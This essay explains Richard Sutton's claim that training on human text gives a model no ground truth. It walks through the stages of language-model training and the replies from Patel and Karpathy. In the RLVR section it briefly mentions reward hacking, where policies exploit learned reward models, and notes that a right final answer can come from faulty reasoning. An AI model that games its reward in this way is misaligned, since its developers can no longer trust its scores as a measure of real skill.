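# Sutton's argument that imitation has no ground truth, and whether a model trained on human text can be the starting point for reinforcement learning

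## What are the two kinds of learning in dispute?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs, which their developers train in two broad phases. In the first, called pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text. In the second, the model produces its own answers, and the developers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

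Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which is learning to act by copying recorded examples of what others did in each situation. Training a model on scores of its own attempts is reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning to act by trying actions and becoming more likely to take those that bring more reward.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning. He thinks a model trained on human text is the wrong starting point for reinforcement learning, because imitating text involves no ground truth and so cannot yield prior knowledge. Ground truth is whatever one can check a prediction or an action against to decide whether it was right. Many people who train language models disagree, and think a model can begin learning by trial and error only because of what it has already learned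 by imitation.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Take a line from a school worksheet that somebody once put on the web: "A farmer has 7 crates of 12 apples and sells 30 apples. How many are left? Answer: 54." During pretraining the model receives everything up to "Answer:" and spreads its probability over all the tokens in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up what came next on the page and computes a loss, a number that measures how poor the prediction was. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

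loss = −ln p(actual next token | text so far)

If "54" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. With a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and with a probability of 1 it is zero.

The program then changes each of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This raises the probability of "54" and, since the probabilities must sum to one, lowers the combined probability of the other tokens. The same thing happens at every position of every document, so "crates" and "sells" are targets as well as the answer. The average of this loss over a body of text is called cross-entropy.

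The model reads the next token of the same document whatever it predicted, so a bad guess doesn't affect what it reads afterwards. The training program also always has the complete target, including tokens to which the model gave almost no probability. A learner that had to find "54" by trial and error might take a long time.

To write text, a program draws a token from the same network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

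### Acting for reward

A reinforcement learner observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was and so defines the learner's goal. It isn't told which action was right. It then observes the new situation, which its action helped bring about, and repeats the process. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton describes this stream of sensation, action and reward as the foundation of intelligence. He doesn't insist on a particular reward; for a chess player it is winning the game, and for a squirrel it may involve nuts.

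The reward applies only to what the learner did. A chess program that loses a game receives a signal that it lost, but not a list of the moves it should have played. It has to find better moves by trying them.

Sutton divides such a learner into four parts. One is perception, which builds up a sense of where the learner is now. The other three come up constantly in the dispute:

- The policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.
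- The value function predicts how well things will turn out in the long run from the present situation. Sutton's example is again chess. A player captures a piece, the predicted chance of winning goes up, and that rise immediately reinforces the capture, long before the game is over. This is temporal-difference learning, one of the methods that made Sutton's name.
- The transition model is the learner's prediction of what will happen if it takes a given action. Sutton stresses that the learner gets this mostly from watching what follows its actions, with the reward as a small though crucial part.

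Sutton uses "world model" to mean a transition model. Others in the field use the phrase more loosely, for any internal representation of how the world is, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from this difference in usage.

A language model fits this vocabulary. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities that the network assigns. An imitation prior is a policy learned by imitation and then used as the starting point for reinforcement learning. Imitation and reinforcement learning differ in the quantity that training optimizes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) models a run of imitation as a series of saved versions of a model along which the cross-entropy against some target text never rises, and a run of reinforcement learning as a series along which the expected reward never falls. This is a simplification,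 since both quantities fluctuate in real runs.

### One question through four stages

The usual training pipeline has four stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Developers vary the recipe, and most don't publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data and method at each step for the institute's family of models of the same name.

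#### Pretraining

Olmo 3 pretrains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and other crawled text, with a large share from academic PDFs. That text might include a worksheet with the problem about the farmer's apples. If it does, the training program compares the model's prediction with the next token on the page, which the page's author wrote for reasons unrelated to training a model. If the worksheet misprinted the answer as 45, the program would compute the loss against 45.

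The base model is the model after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. Given the apple question, it may answer 54, or it may produce another question about apples, since worksheets often follow one question with another.

Even this stage relies less exclusively on web pages than it used to. Ettinger and colleagues follow the main run with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens that they selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. They deliberately include instructions with answers, and traces of step-by-step reasoning, to prepare the model for later stages. Midtraining still uses the next-token loss. So a base model today has often seen a good deal of text chosen to make the later stages easier, which complicates any attempt to credit or blame "human text" for what the model does.

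#### Supervised fine-tuning

Now the developer wants the model to answer when someone asks. The classic account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 40 contractors write demonstrations of good answers. The fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts.

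For the apple question, a contractor might write: "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 30 = 54. The farmer has 54 apples left." The training program compares the model's predictions with that answer, token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers commonly count it only on the answer's tokens, not the question's. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes training settings for the earlier OLMo 2 that do this. The model is still imitating people, but a more select group of them. If it gave a higher probability to "There are 54 apples left", which is equally correct, it would still incur a loss at the words where it departed from the contractor's answer.

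The demonstrator no longer has to be a person. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's reasoning model include synthetic examples, in which a model wrote the long chains of reasoning.

#### Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)

Here the model starts to produce its own answers during training. In RLHF the reward comes from a model of human preferences, and building that model takes a step of its own. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a score, so that the answers people preferred would score higher. For a preferred answer with score r₁ and a rejected one with score r₂, the loss is

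loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a gap between scores into a probability. Suppose a contractor prefers the full working of the apple problem to a bare "54", and the reward model scores the working 1.0 higher. Since σ(1.0) is about 0.73, the reward model gives the contractor's choice a probability of about 73%. The loss is minus the log of that probability, or about 0.31. The pretraining loss is likewise minus the log of the probability of something a person did.

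Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an RL algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy towards higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the fine-tuned model. Each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score, so the loop is very short compared with that of a chess program or a squirrel.

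So this stage scores an answer by predicting whether paid contractors would prefer it. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The scoring doesn't use an answer key, so a fluent solution that ended in 57 could in principle outscore a curt "54".

Many developers now replace the RL step with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the human or machine comparisons without a separate reward model, partly because it takes less compute. *Tulu 3* (2024), another open recipe from the Allen Institute, reports that DPO took about 4 hours on one machine where PPO took about 28 hours on two, and that DPO's average scores were slightly better. Olmo 3 also uses DPO at this point, so strictly speaking it has a preference stage but no RLHF. Where developers do run RLHF, it is brief next to pretraining. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive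 Models with Attention* (2026) puts it at between 100 million and 10 billion tokens.

#### Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR)

RLVR takes its reward from an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with the known answer to a sum. *Tulu 3* introduced the name. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the one about the apples, a program extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with the number supplied by the people who compiled the problems. The reward is 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. Nobody supplies the working, so the model can get to 54 by any route, including faulty reasoning.

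*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model that did much to popularise the approach, describes the same kind of accuracy check and a second reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. The model's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them, a failure known as reward hacking. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) names RLVR as the focus of that year, as RLHF was in 2022, but calls pretraining "still the required foundation".

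A right-or-wrong mark can change a policy when attempts at the same prompt are compared with each other. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, the model answers each prompt 16 times, and each answer's reward is compared with the average of the other 15. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts at the apple question reach 54. Each correct attempt then gets 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and each wrong one gets 0 − 4/15, or about −0.27. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, every number is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. When the paper compares two starting models, it therefore keeps only prompts on which each model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

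Coverage is the probability the starting policy gives to the good answers that reinforcement learning has to find. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that reaches 54 on 5% of its attempts has about a 56% chance of reaching it at least once in 16 tries.

Developers can leave stages out, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying RLVR directly to the base model. Training and evaluating the main 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took roughly 56 days, about 47 on the base model and about 9 on everything after it.

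After the last stage of training, developers normally fix the model's weights and deploy it. The model can still use information in the text it is given, but its weights don't change until someone trains it again. This pipeline doesn't include continual learning, which means updating a model's weights from its own experience while it is in use.

### The exchange so far

Patel, who interviews many AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published his conversation with Sutton on 26 September 2025. Sutton was an awkward guest for supporters of language models. He wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, and he also wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay that many builders of language models cite in support of their work.

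Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, replied on his blog on 1 October with *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He accepts much of the criticism but defends pretraining as a practical way to avoid starting from scratch. Three days later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel wrote that he now understood Sutton's position much better than he had during their conversation, but still thought that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other.

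In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's AI company, and founded a start-up called Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student who had also worked at Keen. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes its aim as intelligence that comes from experience at run time, without the large stored datasets that language models depend on.

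## What does Sutton argue?

In his interview with Patel, Sutton moves between two arguments without saying so, though a reader could accept either one and reject the other. The conceptual argument is that text gives a learner nothing to be right or wrong about, so nothing it learns from text can count as prior knowledge. The historical argument is that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in the end in AI.

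### The argument from ground truth

Patel put the usual defence of pretraining to him, that imitation lets a model get some answers right and so gives later training something to reward. Sutton disagreed, and his reasons amount to this:

1. A prior is an initial belief about some truth. Where there is no truth, there is no prior knowledge.
2. A goal fixes what the right action is. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward.
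3. What happens next decides whether a prediction about the world was right.
4. Training on text gives a model no goal.
5. Training on text gives a model no predictions about what will happen, only about what a person would say.
6. So training on text gives a model no prior knowledge, either of what to do or of how the world works.

After pretraining, a base model gives "54" a certain probability in the earlier example of the farmer's apples. On Sutton's view, this shows only that the model has learned to continue a page as people do, not that it believes 54 apples are left or that "54" would be a good thing to write. If most worksheets had contained the misprint 45, the model would have learned that just as readily, and nothing in its training would have marked it as a mistake.

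Patel objected to step 4 by proposing that next-token prediction is itself a goal. Sutton replied that it doesn't change the world, because predicting tokens has no influence on which tokens arrive. He likes the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A system that only predicts, however accurately, therefore has no goal in the sense that matters to him.

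On step 5, Patel said that a model can answer when asked what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said the answer was not a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model would not be surprised if the user said something else. By surprise he means that the unexpected response changes the system. Patel then mentioned models that notice halfway through a problem that their approach has failed, and start again. This did not persuade Sutton, who said that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

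The point about surprise adds the condition that the model must adjust when its prediction is wrong. Step 3 requires only that events decide whether the prediction was right. A weather forecast in yesterday's newspaper was right or wrong, although the newspaper can't learn from it. So Sutton uses "no ground truth" for two complaints, that there is no fact for the model's output to match and that the model doesn't adjust when it fails to match. Continual learning would answer the second complaint, but it wouldn't by itself give the model a fact to match.

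### Where critics attack it

Steps 4 and 5 describe training on text only, whereas the people Sutton is arguing with want to train on text first and add a goal afterwards. Once a developer adds an answer key, the apple problem has a right answer, and the base model's tendency towards "54" counts as a guess made in advance. Step 1 requires a truth to exist, but the learner need not have had access to it while forming the belief.

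In the same passage, Sutton says that people can give a reinforcement learner knowledge about the right thing to do, because the learner can then check it against reward. He therefore needs to explain why a policy learned from text can't be part of what people supply. He could say that the base model's probabilities were estimates of what a page would contain, not of what would earn reward. That is true, but the two are related, because most people who write worksheets are trying to get the answers right. Sutton makes the same point when he describes language models as mimicking people, who do have a model of the world.

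Most of the other objections fall on one step or another:

- Some defenders of pretraining hold that a starting policy is useful whenever it makes good answers likely enough to find, whatever it is or isn't a belief about. They reject the definition of a prior in step 1.
- Rewards can be poor guides to what is right, particularly when they come from a model of human preferences. This is a problem for step 2, which lets reward define the right action.
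- The next token of a document is arguably something that happens, and it does check the model's prediction. If so, steps 3 and 5 don't fit together as Sutton wants. Patel's suggestion that prediction is a goal is an attack on step 4.
- A model that went on updating its weights in use would change when events went against it, which would remove Sutton's point about surprise and with it much of his case for step 5.

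Sutton also denies that children learn by imitation. None of the six steps depends on this claim. But if children do begin by copying and later use what they copied, at least one kind of learner gets a working prior in the way he says is impossible.

### The exception for mathematics

Patel suggested that models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad must have had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton agreed that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding the proof. He called mathematics "more like standard planning", because the consequences of a mathematical operation can be computed, while those of an action in the physical world have to be learned.

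He explained the difference more fully in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast that the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital recorded after he founded Oak Lab. In Go, the programmers know what each move does to the board. In mathematics, Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, computes what each step does to the state of the proof. Most of life has no such known rules, so an agent would have to learn its transition model and then plan with it. Sutton said that the field has no example of a system doing both, though he suspected somebody would find a counterexample. MuZero, a DeepMind system cited in a paper he co-wrote in 2025, is one. It played Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. In the same conversation, Javed narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the system discovers for itself, which is easier to defend.

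The exception weakens Sutton's argument more than he acknowledged in the interview. The language models that now search for proofs were first trained to imitate text. If they have since acquired a goal, then what they learned about proofs from text can be checked against reward, and by his own standard it looks like prior knowledge. His distinction may still support the argument for robots or for running a business, but it can't support the general claim that text never yields a prior.

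### Verification

Sutton had a version of this idea long before language models. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, a short essay he published on his website in November 2001, he proposed a "Verification Principle": an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and fix the errors, and the system can't grow beyond what they can monitor.

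Sutton was writing about systems that people built by hand. His examples show that one part of a system can have verification while another lacks it. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, verified its choice of move by searching through the positions that would follow. But it couldn't search to the end of the game, so it scored those positions with a formula that people had tuned, and it never checked that formula. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, did check and improve its own scoring. Neither program had to find out what its moves would do, because the rules of the game determine that. Sutton contrasts this with carrying a bagel to the office of a colleague who might not be there.

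The essay's last target is Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Such a database can contain the sentence "Birds have wings" but cannot check it. The complaint easily extends to language models, although they aren't databases of sentences and nobody typed their contents in. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton asked what keeps the knowledge in a language model correct, and answered that people did a lot of post-training, made sure it was correct and then froze it.

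The 2001 position is milder than the 2025 one in one respect. The principle has degrees, since a system can verify some of what it knows and not the rest. In a companion note written the day before, Sutton (2001) says that an AI must be able to verify the knowledge "that it has gained or been given", so people can supply knowledge if the system can test it. He also explains why this is a demanding requirement. "There is a book on the table" takes a few words to write, but even part of its verification would involve what one sees and feels when picking the book up.

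### The bitter lesson

Patel asked Sutton why one couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience. Without returning to ground truth, Sutton answered that one can always start with human knowledge, and that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that it has ended badly every time. He said that researchers become too committed to human knowledge, though he noted that he was speculating about why, and that methods that scale then overtake them.

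In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton starts from the observation that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who treat the amount available as fixed have few ways to improve a system except by building in what they know about the problem. This works, but within a few years far more computation is available, and a general method that can use it does better. Sutton writes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but that they tend to. Working on one takes time from the other, researchers become attached to their choice, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

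He supports this with four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Some twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision first looked for edges and simple solids, but later replaced these methods with neural networks that assume very little about images. Sutton concludes that building in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that in the long run it plateaus and even holds back progress.

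This argument against pretraining differs from the one about ground truth because it generalises from a handful of episodes. One good counterexample would weaken it, even if the meaning of "prior" stayed the same. Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about seventy years of history and doesn't necessarily apply to the next seventy.

It is also unclear that language models belong with the methods that lost in the essay's cases. Those methods mostly relied on rules and features written by hand, while some of the winning methods learned from human data. Sutton credits the success of deep learning in speech recognition partly to "huge training sets", which consist largely of recordings that people made and transcribed. A language model resembles these systems at least as much as it resembles a hand-built chess program. In a lecture at MIT, reported by The Tech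 (2026), Sutton described language models as both an example and a counterexample, since they scale with computation but rely on the human knowledge in their data. He said "we just have to see" whether another approach will supersede them.

The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. In the essay, human knowledge is real knowledge that helps for a while. In the interview, Sutton calls language models a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and says that they do better the more of it they get. Yet a few minutes earlier he had said that they have no prior knowledge at all. The Verification Principle could make his position consistent. On that reading, the text holds knowledge for the people who wrote it, but the model can't check it and so doesn't know it. But "no prior knowledge" would then mean only "nothing the model can verify yet", a weaker claim that a developer who is about to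 add a reward could accept.

### What the "Era of Experience" paper says about human data

Five months before the interview appeared, Sutton made the case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, a former student who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. They say that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, and that it has given models a breadth that earlier reinforcement learners lacked. They object to relying on human data because it runs out, not because it lacks ground truth. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, developers have used up or will soon use up most of the data good enough to improve a strong system. They add that the data can't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, because nobody has discovered them yet.

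Silver and Sutton object more strongly to human judgement as a source of reward. When an expert rates a health assistant's advice without waiting to see whether it works, the assistant can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They call this an "impenetrable ceiling". They want grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results. People can still supply these signals, for example by saying whether a cake tasted good after eating it, rather than judging the recipe in advance.

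Human text can also pass on human mistakes. A system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments. Without similar contact with the world, Silver and Sutton argue, an agent becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already believe.

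Silver and Sutton's leading example suggests that human data can still be a useful place to start. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, began with around 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians. It then produced about a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, with a formal proving system to check them. Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof to show how far experience can go beyond human examples, but it also follows the approach Patel defended, which is to start with human examples and add a reward afterwards.

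To explain why language models moved the field away from classic reinforcement learning, Silver and Sutton write that "strong priors from human data reduced the reliance on exploration". They mean this partly as a complaint, since less exploration also means fewer discoveries. But the paper Sutton co-wrote in April calls these priors strong, and in September he denied that they exist. Silver may have written the phrase, but the paper also describes today's technology, with suitable algorithms, as a sufficient foundation for what the two want to build.

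### Oak Lab and the statements of 2026

Sutton's start-up, Oak Lab, gives some idea of what he would do instead. When he announced it, he wrote that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas, BetaKit reports. The lab hopes eventually to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on only 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current memory chips and might take five to ten years. Sutton calculates that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so it would be enough to run such an agent on 2,000 watts today.

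The lab's methods use each piece of experience once, as it arrives. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own*, one of them, NetworkIDBD, is meant to give credit only to signals that predict something, whereas standard training also absorbs noise. The name Oak comes from "options and knowledge", a design that Sutton presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. The abstract, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, describes a reinforcement learner whose parts all learn continually. The agent picks a feature of its situation, sets itself the task of bringing it about, learns a skill for that task, learns to predict the skill's results, and plans with those predictions. The design has no phase in which the agent copies people.

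In the podcast, though, Sutton sounded friendlier to prior knowledge than he had a year earlier. "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge," he said, adding that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language. He estimated that language use is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", without giving a basis for the figure, and objected that people treat it as though it were all of intelligence.

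He was less accommodating about synthetic data, which is training data generated by a program. Many developers hope it will help models get past the limits of human text, but Sutton called it "a big mistake". He argued that the world is vastly more complicated than any program that simulates it, and includes things like wear in a robot's motors and what other people are thinking. Javed added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is any good. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep fixing the simulator whenever it doesn't match real driving, and that an agent should learn and correct its own simulator. These objections are persuasive for cars and drones, but much less so for mathematics, where a proof checker can sort good synthetic examples from bad ones and where Sutton already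 accepts that the rules are known.

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* covers a speech on creativity and discovery that Sutton gave in June 2026. He said that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. In his view, generative AI produces many variations but can't tell which of the new ones are good, so it loses the valuable ideas it produces. The evaluation can come from a person who picks the best of several images, or from a clear goal such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs.

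This is recognisably the argument about ground truth, limited to what The Decoder calls "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its own output at run time. Sutton also listed systems that he does consider capable of true discovery. They include AlphaGo and AlphaZero, as well as AlphaProof, which started from human proofs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on a language model. AlphaFold is also on the list, which is odd because it learned to predict protein structures mainly from structures that laboratories had already worked out.

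### Has he softened the claim?

The list from the June speech is the best evidence that he has. Claude Code was made by pretraining a model on human text and then training it further with rewards, and Sutton lists it alongside AlphaZero. If imitation gave such a system nothing to build on, its success at discovery would be hard to explain. The podcast offers further evidence. Sutton spoke there of people putting "all this knowledge" into a language model, and objected mainly that the weights never change afterwards. Javed went further and said that any amount of pretraining is fine, and that the only big disagreement is over not letting models learn after it. Sutton was in the room and didn't contradict him, though he may not have agreed.

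There is also a good case that he was only restating his earlier view. He introduced the remark about prior knowledge by saying, correctly, that he had made the same point at the start of *The Bitter Lesson*. He was answering a question about AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which are programs that have a reward. In the 2025 interview he had already allowed that people can give prior knowledge to a learner with a reward. He then explained that once robots learn from experience, engineers will copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning, so knowledge from the internet could be dismissed. The prior knowledge he has in mind for the long run is what an earlier agent learned for itself.

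He was no more conciliatory in his other appearances that summer. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July, he again said that researchers should let agents discover things themselves instead of building in what people have discovered. He also still objected to calling a neural network a "model".

Sutton seems to have dropped the inference in step 6. In these 2026 statements he still insists that a learner needs something to check itself against and must keep learning from it. But he doesn't repeat the claim that text can supply no prior knowledge, and some of what he says assumes that it can. This is close to his position in 2001, when he accepted knowledge that people had given a machine as long as the machine could verify it. He hasn't said that he withdraws the stronger claim, though he may not have been asked.

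## Is the next word a ground truth, and about what?

During pretraining, the training program checks each prediction against the actual next token in the text. That token looks like a ground truth, and Patel relied on it in the essay he wrote after the interview. "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL," he argued, with an episode one token long and a reward that depends on how well the model predicted the real token. His argument holds mathematically for a single token on a single page, but not for a whole body of text.

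### Imitation as one-token reinforcement learning

Write π(a) for the probability that the model gives to token a after some text, and a* for the token that the page contains. Suppose the model draws a token and earns a reward of 1 if it has drawn a*, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward J is then just the probability of drawing a*:

J = π(a*)

Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π,

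∇J = ∇π(a*) = π(a*) ∇log π(a*)

Pretraining lowers −log π(a*), so it follows ∇log π(a*). The two gradients point the same way and differ only by the factor π(a*). If the model gives "54" a probability of 0.5 in the apple problem, the reinforcement learning step is half the size of the pretraining step, and at a probability of 0.01 it is a hundredth of the size. So far Patel's description holds, and pretraining is the version that doesn't need to explore, because the training program always supplies the answer.

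The trouble starts when the same text continues differently on different pages. Take a set of customer-service transcripts in which customers ask, "Will my refund arrive by Friday?" Suppose the agents answered "yes" 60% of the time and "no" the other 40%, and nothing earlier in the transcripts separates the two cases. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "yes". Its average log score, which is minus the pretraining loss, is

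0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)

and this is highest at p = 0.6. Its average reward for matching the record is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which keeps rising until p = 1. A model that says "yes" 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, and one that always says "yes" earns 0.6. Pretraining therefore produces a model that answers as the agents did, while reinforcement learning with this reward produces one that never says "no".

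The factor π(a*) causes this, although for a single token it seemed to change only the step size. It gives pages that say "yes" more weight as p rises, and pages that say "no" less. If a single adjustable number controls p through the function σ from the reward-model formula, the average push on that number from pretraining is 0.6 − p, which is zero at p = 0.6. The average push from reinforcement learning is 0.2p(1 − p), which stays positive until p reaches 1.

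A reward of 1/π(a*) for a match, instead of 1, would restore the equivalence because it cancels the factor of π(a*). But the reward would then depend on the learner's own probabilities, and ordinary tasks don't give a larger reward for a success just because the learner assigned it a low probability.

### What the log score rewards

Patel wrote that the model receives reward in proportion to how well it predicted the true token, so he wasn't proposing a 0/1 reward. On that reading, the model's action is its whole set of probabilities, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token, a*.

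Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't expect to do better than by reporting the probabilities they really hold. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The log score is strictly proper. If outcomes occur with probabilities q and the forecast is p, the expected score falls short of the best possible by

Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when p and q are the same. In the refund example, a 60/40 forecast scores −0.67 on average and a 99/1 forecast scores −1.85.

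On any one page, the log score uses only the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. It still tests the whole forecast, because the model has to make the same forecast every time it sees the same preceding text, whichever token comes next, and giving more probability to one token leaves less for the others.

So a base model's probabilities can be right or wrong, and Sutton's complaint that a language model has no right thing to say is mistaken about the forecast. But he has a point about the text the model generates. A program that generates text has to draw one token from those probabilities, and the log score doesn't apply to the draw. If the model tells one customer "no", that isn't a mistake under that score, since it should draw "no" 40% of the time.

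Treating the forecast as the action also removes most of what makes reinforcement learning distinctive. The training program can compute how the score would change for every possible forecast, so the model doesn't need to learn by trial and error.

### What was written, what will happen and what is best to say

One can check the answer "yes" against what the agent wrote in the transcript, against the bank account on Friday, or against what would have been best to tell the customer. Suppose that refunds arrive by Friday only 30% of the time. A model that puts 60% on "yes" is perfectly accurate about what the agents wrote, but the 60% would badly mislead anyone who read it as a forecast about refunds. The best reply may be "probably not", which none of the agents wrote. Which reply is best depends on what the speaker wants to achieve, and pretraining doesn't supply such an aim.

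Sutton grants at most that a language model has a ground truth about what people write, and Patel concedes in his essay that the next token is only evidence of what a human was likely to say. Patel thinks it matters more whether a model of people helps a learner start learning from real ground truth, and he calls the choice between "world model" and "model of humans" semantic. He also objects that Sutton's side defines a world model by how it should be built and ignores what the finished model can do. His objection to the label is fair, but it doesn't settle how well a model trained on text can predict events.

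Sutton also draws too sharp a line between what people write and what happens, because people write down what happened. A laboratory notebook gives a procedure and then the result, and a saved terminal session contains a command and then the computer's output. In the refund transcript, both the "yes" and the customer's reaction to it are training targets. A base model trained on transcripts predicts at every turn what a person will say in response, although Sutton told Patel that language models make no such prediction.

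Sutton is closer to the truth about supervised fine-tuning, because the loss there usually covers only the assistant's own tokens, which are the model's actions rather than the world's response.

### What goes wrong when a predictor starts to act

Even when text records consequences, they are the consequences of someone else's actions. The model's output never changes the next token in its training data. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show what can go wrong when such a model starts to act.

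One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, and both are perfectly accurate predictions about the expert.

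When the model plays, it picks box 1 at random and then gives the prize a probability of 1 of being inside, though the true chance is a half. In the records, a choice of box 1 was good evidence that the prize was there, because the expert's knowledge caused the choice. The model's own choice isn't based on that knowledge, but the model treats it as the same evidence.

Ortega and colleagues solve the problem by treating the model's own action as an intervention, which they write as do(a). An intervention comes from outside the process that produced the data, so it is no evidence about what came before it. For the two boxes:

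P(prize | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

They conclude that a system can't learn anything about the world from its own actions, only from their effects. They illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer the restaurant serves cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it serves tacos, and makes the same mistake the next time.

The problem disappears when the model can see everything the expert saw, because the expert's action then reveals no hidden information. The apple question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a model can copy a competent writer without being misled in this way. The agents who answered the refund question, however, could presumably see the customer's account. A model makes the mistake from the box game if it copies their confident "yes" without seeing the account and then continues as if the money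 were on its way.

Learning from its own turns at the game would correct the model's prediction. Half of its boxes would contain frogs, so it would soon predict a prize half the time. Sutton's case for learning from the results of one's own actions is strong here. It applies wherever demonstrators know something they leave out of the record, which is often the case.

#### Errors that compound

A model that acts can also reach situations that its training data doesn't cover. Once it has written one strange sentence, it has to continue a text that no person would have written. Next-token prediction is an instance of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning.

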